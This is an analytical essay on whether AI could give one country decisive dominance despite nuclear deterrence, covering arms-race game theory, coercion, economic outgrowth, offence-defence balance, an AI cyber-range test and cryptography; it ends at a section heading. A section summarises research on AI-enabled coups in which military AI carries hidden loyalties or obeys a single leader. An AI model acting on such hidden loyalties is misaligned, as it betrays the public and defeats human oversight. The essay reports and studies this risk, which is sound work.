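In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a US race to build superintelligence through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They argue that such a programme makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But in that case rivals also have a strong reason to attack the programme before it succeeds.

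They see three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war, all of them unattractive. Its rivals might not have understood what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The leader might keep the project secret, which would be very hard given the energy, equipment and people involved. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case the leader has no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes matters worse, because if rivals can steal the leader's work, its lead will disappear, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

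Katzke and Futerman model the choice of whether to race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

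The result depends on the low value the paper assigns to winning alone, which reflects the risks of war, loss of control and dictatorship at home. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A government confident that it could control its AI might well value winning that highly. The paper describes a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If that government cares only about its own survival, it will race.

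Trust would be easier to establish if each side could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that this is possible, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are much less optimistic, because they think civilian and military AI are so closely entangled that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. The two papers are about monitoring different things, and a few enormous training projects should be easier to monitor than every military use of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safer AI in use. Shared dangers might give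 rivals a reason to sign such a treaty. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks such as misuse and loss of control to a game model of the race, which opens up possible conditions for cooperation.

### What governments have done

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted MAIM as policy or formally rejected it. Mazarr sees little sign that the United States or China thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most Chinese experts, as he reads the reports, expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Data centres have already become targets in ordinary war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, but attacking a nuclear power to stop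 it from building superintelligence would be a much bigger step.

Diplomacy on AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, has moved slowly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents.

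Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

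None of the reported terms limits how far either country may develop AI, provides for inspections, or rules out attacks on data centres. The incident channel could still help if a large data centre suddenly failed, because the affected government could ask its rival about the failure before deciding that it was under attack.

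## What could a dominant power still do without provoking retaliation?

A government may risk nuclear war to prevent its country's conquest, but it is unlikely to do so over a fishing ground or a trade dispute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy describes this as an upper limit on coercion. A stronger power runs a serious risk of escalation when it threatens a nuclear-armed rival's territory or the survival of its government, but it has much more freedom to coerce that rival over lesser interests.

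*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of superiority that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its opponents while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Examples include new kinds of drone and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, for instance through an effective missile shield, and leave rivals at its holder's mercy.

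Whether an attack provokes nuclear retaliation depends partly on the victim. A cyberweapon that shut down every power station would leave the victim's missiles intact, and the victim might fire them in response. To avoid retaliation, a state with subnuclear dominance would therefore have to use much less than its full strength.

### Limited wars

In 1954 the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb would make all-out war less likely and limited wars more likely. Strategists now call this the stability–instability paradox. If two countries can each retaliate after any nuclear attack, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war over a small loss, so both can fight over minor issues at less risk. Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010) notes that Glenn Snyder, whose 1965 essay is the usual source for the idea, added that one could also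 argue the opposite, since any fighting between nuclear powers might escalate, which gives them a reason to avoid it.

The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, found that a shift from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance was associated with a 950% rise in the probability of a militarised dispute between two states. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object that many earlier statistical studies compared nuclear rivals with pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which had little reason to fight anyway. They used a weighted mix of other pairs to estimate how much conflict three pairs of rivals would have had without nuclear weapons, and only one of the three fitted the paradox. Trager studied how stable the nuclear balance was, whereas Bailo and Goldsmith studied what happened when states acquired nuclear weapons,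 so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

Winning a limited war against a nuclear power is also difficult. *Threading the Needle* (2025) examines 13 demands that one nuclear power made of another, backed by the threat of a limited conventional victory. Five worked, and in each of them the power making the demand had a strong second-strike capability and could win without doing anything that seemed likely to provoke escalation. In 1999, for example, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts in Indian-administered Kashmir. India stayed on its side of the line that divides the region and retook enough posts that Pakistan agreed to withdraw its remaining troops. In 2001–02 India massed troops to make Pakistan stop supporting militants, but no limited attack seemed likely to succeed, and Pakistan did not give in.

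A dominant power could do more without provoking retaliation, because it could win faster. In Peter Schram's model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the risk of accidental nuclear war builds up as fighting continues. Suppose, using invented figures, that this risk is 1% in each week of fighting, and that a war between equals has a 5% chance each week of ending conventionally. The war then has about a 17% chance of becoming nuclear. If one side has a 95% chance of winning, the war ends about five times sooner under Schram's formula, and the nuclear risk falls to about 4%. Schram thinks this helps to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully. But his model leaves out the possibility that a bigger opening attack is itself more alarming.

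The weaker side can deliberately make limited war more dangerous. Pakistan's nuclear posture involves dispersing its weapons early in a crisis and giving lower-level commanders authority to use them. An attacker then has to avoid more targets and worry about more people who could use a nuclear weapon, but the risk of accidents also rises for everyone.

### Small steps and deniable pressure

A stronger power may not need to fight. It could take what it wants piece by piece, a tactic called salami slicing. The term goes back to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communist leader in the late 1940s, who boasted of cutting off his rivals "like slices of salami". In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass describes each slice as a fait accompli, in which the aggressor changes the situation and its rival must either accept the change or start a fight to reverse it. Maass cites a finding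 that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threats. The US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* gives Crimea as the classic case. In 2014 Russia took about 10,000 square miles, two million people and most of Ukraine's navy, with almost no bloodshed.

Taking a country's independence in small slices can work because each slice alone justifies only a small risk of nuclear war. Suppose that, compared with staying free and at peace, losing its independence would be half as bad for a country as a nuclear war. The country should then accept up to a 50% risk of nuclear war to stay independent. If an aggressor takes that independence in 100 equal slices, the country should accept only about a 0.5% risk to save any one of them. But if it sees a 10% chance that giving up one slice will lead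 to the loss of all the others, it should accept a risk of about 5% to save that slice.

The aggressor therefore has to convince its rival that it will stop. Maass lists this as one of five conditions that favour salami tactics. The other four are that retaliation would be damaging, that the change is hard to reverse, that the change is easy to make, and that the aggressor expects further gains. A dominant power could easily meet most of these conditions, but its strength would make it harder to convince anyone that it would stop after its first gain.

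A dominant power can sometimes avoid retaliation by denying responsibility. A government can blame a border crossing on a lost patrol, or a seizure of land on private citizens. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how AI might extend this to many small, deniable attacks on a rival's industry and military research. If such attacks cut a rival's growth from 3% a year to 2%, its economy would be 18% smaller after 20 years than it would have been otherwise, though no single attack would have been worth going to war over. The essay also describes propaganda that convinces a rival's elite that resistance is hopeless, but suggests that leaders with good AI advisers of their own would be hard to manipulate.

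### Where is the threshold?

The same essay describes unpredictability as the main problem with this strategy. Whether a government escalates may depend on its fear of losing power, on domestic politics or on a leader's sense of honour. The government might tolerate years of pressure and then react violently to something minor.

The war in Ukraine shows how hard it is to find the threshold for retaliation. Euromaidan Press' *US warned Russia it would "be very, very sorry"* (2026) reports Admiral Rob Bauer's account of a nuclear threat in autumn 2022, when he chaired NATO's Military Committee. With about 20,000 Russian troops facing capture near the Dnipro river, the Kremlin telephoned Paris, London and Washington to warn that it might use nuclear weapons. The United States answered that it would respond to a nuclear strike by destroying Russia's forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons.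 Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but it is unclear whether the American reply deterred it or it had been bluffing.

Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russia's nuclear threats limited American military support for Ukraine under President Biden but had lost much of their force by late October 2025. By then, Western governments had seen Ukraine and its supporters cross several of Russia's declared red lines without a nuclear response.

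When a dominant power takes a small step and meets no retaliation, it learns only that this step did not cross its rival's real threshold. A series of such steps may carry a large total risk even though each one looks safe. If every step had an independent 2% chance of provoking a nuclear response, a power that took 35 steps would have about an even chance of provoking one.

### Outgrowing a rival

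Economic growth is a much safer route to dominance, since it gives a rival no attack to retaliate against. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%. After 20 years the first is about 105 times larger (1.3²⁰ ÷ 1.03²⁰). It could then spend more on its armed forces than the rival's entire output by using just 1% of its own. The rival would be 81% richer than at the start and would have lost no territory.

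The rival's arsenal could still protect it for some time. If both countries spent the same share of output on the contest, a leader with 105 times the rival's output still could not afford a missile shield that costs 3,000 times as much as the missiles it stops. At these growth rates, the leader would need about 34 years to be able to afford one.

No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year for long. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether AI could make such growth possible and let one country outgrow all the others. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson mainly argues that once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can invest its output in more of them, which will produce more output to invest, so growth would accelerate. He notes that most economists do not expect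 a large acceleration.

He illustrates the idea with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. A country's growth rate in this model is proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose country A starts with twice the output of country B and initially grows at 4% a year to B's 2%. A will be three times as large as B after 12.5 years, six times after 20, and 26 times after 24. The equation gives A infinite output after 25 years, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth.

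Davidson then considers four objections:

- **Trade.** Countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader, or its own bloc, would need more than half. Davidson thinks an AI boom might take the United States to about 70%, and it already passes 50% together with its allies.
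- **Self-sufficiency.** No country can make advanced chips alone. If the leader stopped trading, everyone's output might fall sharply, perhaps to a third in his example. But a country whose economy was doubling every year would soon recover, and could use the threat of a break to get better terms.
- **Copying.** Discovering a technology is harder than imitating it, which is partly how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century.
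- **Precedent.** If 51% of the world economy can leave 49% behind, a majority of that 51% could later do the same to its partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

He finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Its effect is large even in the simple example of 30% and 3% growth, if the rival can reach the output that the leader had some years earlier:

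| Years of growth | Leader's size relative to a rival that cannot copy | Rival copies ten years late | Rival copies five years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 105 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1,080 | 14 | 3.7 |

A lead of a fixed number of years matters more when growth is faster. If the leader's output doubled every year, a rival five years behind would produce 1/32 as much.

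Davidson expects a lot of copying by default, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. For instance, American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, and many of the new robots would be built and kept in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. He thinks a bloc of democracies might extend today's restrictions on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

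A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to be much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know anything worth leaking. In that case, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That is a big assumption, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

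A dominant country could also grow by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that learned to use the rest could become vastly richer without taking foreign territory. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take 90% of the solar system's resources, or only about 60%. Even 60% could make a temporary lead permanent, because most of the resources would be taken by the time rivals caught up in technology. A rival could threaten war to stop this, but it would be risking the destruction of its own cities over places it had never used.

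### What an arsenal did for the Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads could not make its factories more productive, keep friendly governments in power in eastern Europe or stop its republics from leaving in 1991. The Soviet collapse shows that a nuclear power can lose its empire and system of government without suffering an attack that would justify retaliation. It is weaker evidence that a richer rival can cause such a collapse, because the Soviet Union also had serious economic and political problems of its own making.

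Russia's nuclear weapons still effectively protect it from invasion. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia used nuclear threats to deter NATO from intervening directly in Ukraine and to limit the aid that Western countries sent. NATO has not sent troops to fight there, though its members had other reasons for caution. The threats did not stop Finland and Sweden from joining NATO, or reverse Russia's economic decline relative to the United States and China.

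Economic superiority has not given the United States control over Russia. Winter-Levy says sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have an extremely mixed record, at best, of coercing nuclear-armed states. He adds that the United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents without nuclear weapons, despite its overwhelming technological superiority. A lead of 100 to one might work better than past leads, but much of what a dominant power wants from others may depend on their cooperation.

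### Seizing power from within

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters foreign governments, but it does not stop a group from taking over its own country, because nobody would use nuclear weapons on a capital city to stop a coup. The group would also inherit the country's weapons and the protection they give against foreign intervention.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make such a takeover much easier. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. AI systems could replace those people and obey only one leader. The head of an AI company could also build hidden loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup and design weapons. The three authors are writing about AI more capable than any in use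 at the time. They propose safeguards including independent checks for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it to take power.

After a coup in the leading AI country, other countries' arsenals would still deter the new rulers from attacking them, as long as those rulers feared the damage. But if the rulers had obedient AI in every ministry, they could stop companies from selling technology abroad. Davidson considers such sales the main obstacle to a country outgrowing the rest of the world.

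### Using the threat early

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a nuclear power that expects to fall far behind might see no better option than starting a war before the leader moves beyond the reach of retaliation. Such a state could also use its arsenal to bargain for limits on the leader's growth or a share of the gains, or it could use sabotage to slow the leader down.

Suppose the leader expects to gain G from its growth but would end up with a net loss of L after a nuclear war. The declining state threatens to create a risk k of war unless it receives a share s of the gains. The leader does better by agreeing as long as s is below k(G + L)/G. If L is 20 times G, a 1% risk of war would justify handing over up to 21% of the gains.

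The leader could stop paying under such a deal once it had pulled far enough ahead to block retaliation. The declining state would therefore do better to seek advanced factories in its own territory, or other things the leader could not easily take back, than a promise of future income. It would also have to make its threat believable. Nuclear threats meant to force concessions have usually failed, and this one would risk millions of lives over another country's prosperity.

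The threat is harder still because the declining state's bargaining position is strongest at the start, when its weapons are most secure but it has the least proof of danger. If the leader grew by 30% a year and its rival by 3%, the leader would be only twice as large as its rival after three years, and the rival might still hope to catch up.

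## When does technology let a weaker defender hold out?

A strong enough defence would stop even an attacker that does not fear retaliation. How strong it must be depends on how much richer the attacker is and on whether the defender keeps its advantage as both sides spend more.

### Measuring the balance

Offence-defence theory took its usual form in a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. He wanted to explain the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too. The dilemma is mild if defending is easier than attacking and if rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Small states can then hold off large ones. A border fortress meets both conditions, since it is hard to capture and cannot be used to invade.

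Defending can be easier than attacking in two senses. A dollar of defence may cancel more than a dollar of attack, or an army may do better by waiting than by striking first. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed using only the first sense. They defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to beat a defender's $1 billion, the balance is 3.

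The same equipment can give very different results, and this weakness in the measure matters a great deal to a small country. Biddle (2001) argues in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* that the balance between attack and defence depends mainly on strategic and tactical choices, and finds that these choices explain events better than technology does. In March 1918, for instance, German troops broke through British trenches with weapons much like those that had failed for three years.

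The balance also depends on geography, so it differs between an island and a plain. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's approach to Taiwan. They conclude that drones could help Taiwan wear down an invasion force and disrupt that force's supplies, but only if Taiwan can buy drones cheaply, keep producing them and change how its forces fight.

Governments have often misjudged the balance between attack and defence before a war. In 1914 most expected quick victories for whoever attacked, but machine guns and trenches produced a stalemate. In 1939 France and Britain expected another stalemate, but Germany defeated France in six weeks. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful balance that affects how likely and how severe wars are. The cost ratio still helps to estimate what a defender would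 need, even if nobody can be sure of its value in advance.

### How rich an attacker can a defender resist?

The defence advantage, k, is the number of dollars the attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. The defender survives only while it has more than 1/k of the attacker's resources, so if k is fixed, the defender eventually loses to an attacker that keeps growing faster than it does. The table assumes that the two sides start equal, that the attacker grows by 30% a year and the defender by 3%, and that both spend the same share of their output on the contest.

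| Defence advantage (k) | Years the defender can hold out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 59 |

Each tenfold improvement in defence gains only about ten more years.

An attacker with other uses for its money may commit a smaller share of its output than the defender does. If the defender spends 20% of its output on the contest and the attacker spends 1%, a tenfold defensive advantage lets the defender hold out against an attacker up to 200 times richer. But the attacker can choose its victims one at a time. Twenty countries with one unit of resources each and a tenfold advantage could together resist an attacker with 100 units, but each would fall if it fought alone, as Qin's rivals did.

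Wealth would stop mattering only if k were enormous or kept rising. Cheaper weapons are unlikely to achieve this, and missile defence requires the defender to spend far more than the attacker. Encryption is the best-known candidate, and two others are distance and a defence with no weak point for the attacker to exploit.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that doubling both sides' spending often shifts the advantage between attacker and defender, contrary to what a fixed ratio implies. In their models of invasion and of software security, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first, but helps the defender once spending is high enough.

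Their invasion model can be illustrated with a border that has ten points where an attacker might break through. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at any point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there to get past. If each side has one unit, the defender has to spread it out, leaving 0.1 units at each point. The attacker concentrates its whole unit at one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With two units on each side, 1.2 get through. With five on each side, the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot break through.

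At that stage a much richer attacker would do no better, because it could not fit more troops into any one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this defensive saturation. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was one reason France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border.

The model covers a single battle, however, and a dominant power could send repeated waves until the defenders were exhausted. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that repeated attacks would not usually change the basic pattern, but they did not examine this in depth.

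The software model concerns "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds *a* and the defender finds *d*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have a(N − d)/N zero days. With 100 flaws, and effort measured by the number each side would find until it has found them all, the results are:

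| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days for an attacker making equal effort | Zero days for an attacker making 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A richer attacker has a huge advantage when the defender finds few flaws, but when the defender finds 90, that attacker ends up with only one more zero day than an attacker no richer than the defender would. Such a defence could survive a large gap in wealth. But it requires the defender to find nearly every flaw, and a single remaining one may be enough for a break-in. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it.

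When missiles are fired at a ship, more spending on both sides means that more of them hit it. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, then on average five out of ten missiles get through, and 50 out of 100. The defender could reach saturation only with a nearly solid wall of interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might eventually reach saturation, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

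### Building defensive technology first

If some technologies favour defenders, governments and companies could try to develop those first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in a 2023 essay and called it "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralised". His examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, secure software and local energy supplies. He hoped such tools would let people protect themselves without a powerful central authority deciding who is dangerous.

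The main objection is that defensive tools also help attackers. A vaccine protects a country from a rival's engineered disease, but it also lets that country release one itself with less risk to its own people. A missile shield is most useful to a power that has just struck first. Software that nobody can break into would protect a dictator's robot soldiers from sabotage.

Who has a defensive tool often matters more than what it does. A vaccine that everyone has makes the disease useless as a weapon, but a vaccine that only the leading power has removes one of the few things that might have restrained that power. Buterin's proposal therefore depends on his preference for open, widely shared tools, which a dominant power would have little reason to share. In a second essay, in 2025, he also accepted that defences might not be ready if superintelligent AI came within a few years. He suggested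 preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

### Software as a test

AI has already made it much easier to search software for flaws, so software is the best place to see whether defenders benefit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards the view that cyber conflict favours attackers, but have reached no consensus.

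Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that a balance between offence and defence exists only for particular operations between particular opponents. She estimates that the Stuxnet attack probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. Much of the attackers' money went on learning how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges, knowledge that is not generally stored on computers. But both sides valued the outcome far more than they spent, so a rich attacker might still think such an attack worth the money.

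Breaking into an ordinary company network has become very cheap. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a simulated network that it had hardened without planting a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 and median time at 15.4 hours.

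Like many general staffs, AISI badly misjudged the balance between attack and defence. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but no security team or AI system to watch for intruders and respond. It also lacked some standard Windows protections and the latest updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying the test did not show that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable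 security team.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) supports his caution. In separate tests, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Active defenders may therefore still make a large difference, though these results are for GPT-6 Astra, not its successor. Many real networks are less secure than AISI's, and Haigh thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided.

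Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might lead different searchers to the same flaws. This would help defenders, because an attacker would be less likely to know of a flaw that nobody else had found. A case from October 2026 offers some support for this idea. It involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers at the security company Calif found them in August, using AI but deciding for themselves where to look. OpenAI and the Google-owned company Wiz later found the same flaws independently, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

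The fix for the PHP flaws came out on 21 October, after word had leaked two days early. Attackers made millions of attempts, but about three weeks later ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) found only a handful of confirmed break-ins. This was partly because the flaws were hard to exploit on live websites, so defenders cannot count on the same result next time.

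Repairing the software was harder than finding the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the PHP team had known of the underlying problem for two years. The team had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and 73% of PHP installations ran versions the team no longer supported. Finding a flaw did not guarantee those installations a fix, and publishing the repair could show attackers where the flaw was.

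There is also little sign yet that PHP's flaws are running out. According to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* (2026), an update less than a month later fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, several of them critical. This could mean that defenders are clearing a backlog or that the backlog is very large. Finding fewer and fewer serious flaws in successive searches, with better tools each time, would suggest that they are running out.

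Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, because a defensive AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers by mistake can do as much harm as an attack. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that this need for care may make it hard for automated defence to keep up, and he recommends starting with low-risk tasks. Searching one's own software for flaws is one of the safer uses. British pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

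Formal verification could protect defenders better than searching for flaws one by one. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. In 2009 an Australian team proved this for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 9,000 lines of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate a program of a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, which is why few companies have tried. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, and a richer attacker gains nothing by searching for a flaw that a proof has ruled out.

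But a proof covers only what its specification describes. It does not stop someone from bribing an administrator, tampering with a chip or bombing the building. It also depends on assumptions about the hardware and on the specification being correct.

For a country facing a dominant power, the gap between the two sides' AI may matter more than the average state of software security. Different searchers are likely to find the same flaws only if their tools are similarly good. In AISI's test, the newer models succeeded every time and the older one never did, which suggests that a gap in ability can open abruptly. A defender using the older model might have concluded that its network was safe. Haigh expects freely available models to match the Astra models during 2027, because such models trail the best by four to six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at six to ten months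 in 2025. A leader that kept its best models secret could have a longer lead, and could use it to copy a rival's secrets or plant hidden access before the rival had tools good enough to notice.

### Would distance protect settled stars?

If people or their machines settle other star systems, distance may do what walls and software cannot. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so nobody could attack it by surprise in the way that a submarine can attack a coastal city. The important question is how fast the weapon travels. Light from the launch arrives first and gives the defender a warning, if the defender is watching and the launch is visible. For two systems ten light years apart, the figures are:

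| Speed of projectile, as a share of light speed | Warning | Energy carried by each kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 years | 0.1 megatons |
| 50% | 10 years | 3 megatons |
| 90% | 13 months | 28 megatons |
| 99% | 37 days | 130 megatons |

A beam of light would give no warning, but an attacker ten light years away would be aiming with information ten years old, and the beam would take ten more years to arrive. By then, a space habitat that had changed its speed by just one metre per second could be 600,000 km from where the attacker expected. A planet cannot dodge like this, so a dispersed society living in habitats would be much safer than one on a single world.

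Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argued in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures* that space settlement would probably lead to catastrophic wars. Settlers would develop into different species with different values and would struggle to read each other's intentions. Distances would be too great for a common government to keep order. Torres doubted that deterrence could replace such a government, and expected many civilisations to have reason to strike first out of fear.

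The problem gets worse as the number of civilisations grows. If each of 1,000 civilisations had an independent 0.1% chance per century of attacking another, the chance of at least one attack in any given century would be 63%. Retaliation would also be slow, and an attacker might hide its identity by launching from empty space.

Others expect defence to win. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has studied the physics of interstellar settlement, has argued that an invader would be at a disadvantage because it has to bring everything with it, while the defender can use the resources of a whole star system. An invading fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, which takes a lot of energy and would be hard to hide. A defender about to lose could also destroy what the invader came for.

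These arguments are partly about different kinds of attack. Distance is a good defence against conquest but a weaker one against destruction, because a projectile does not need to slow down. Energy would not be much of an obstacle either. Accelerating one tonne to 99% of light speed takes about as much energy as the world now uses in a year, but the Sun gives off that much in under two millionths of a second.

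Torres's conclusion therefore holds only if weapons are fast, hard to trace and able to destroy a whole civilisation at once. Forces the victim had hidden between the stars could fire back, and an attack at 10% of light speed would give the victim decades to prepare. The case for defence assumes that settlements are widely dispersed, weapons obey known physics and opponents have roughly equal technology. The last assumption is doubtful for a young settlement facing an old and powerful neighbour. It becomes more plausible if technology eventually reaches physical limits, because the leader would then lose its advantage in knowledge.

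There are more than 10,000 stars within 100 light years of the Sun. A power that held nearly all of them could outspend a single independent system by more than 10,000 to one, though forces from the far side of its territory would need centuries to arrive. If the power committed all its resources, the system could hold out only if distance gave it a defence advantage, k, of at least 10,000.

The expansion of the universe will eventually protect distant groups of galaxies from one another, however wealthy the attacker. More than 100 billion years from now, these groups will be moving apart so fast that nothing sent from one can ever reach another. This will not protect neighbours within the same galaxy, because gravity holds the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars together.

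## How strong a limit is cryptography?

A fixed defence advantage eventually fails if the attacker keeps growing faster than the defender. Encryption is unusual because its users can increase their advantage with almost no extra effort. They scramble a message with a key, a secret string of bits (ones and zeros), and a reader needs the key to unscramble it. An attacker who knows everything except the key can try every possible key in turn, a method known as brute force. Each bit added to the key doubles the length of that search.

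The most widely used cipher of this kind, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), takes about 40% more work with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key, but the attacker's search takes 2^128 (about 340 trillion trillion trillion) times as long. If an attacker's computing power grew by 30% a year, the defender could keep up by adding one bit to the key every 2.6 years. Moving from 128 bits to 256 would offset almost 340 years of such growth.

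### What a brute-force search would cost

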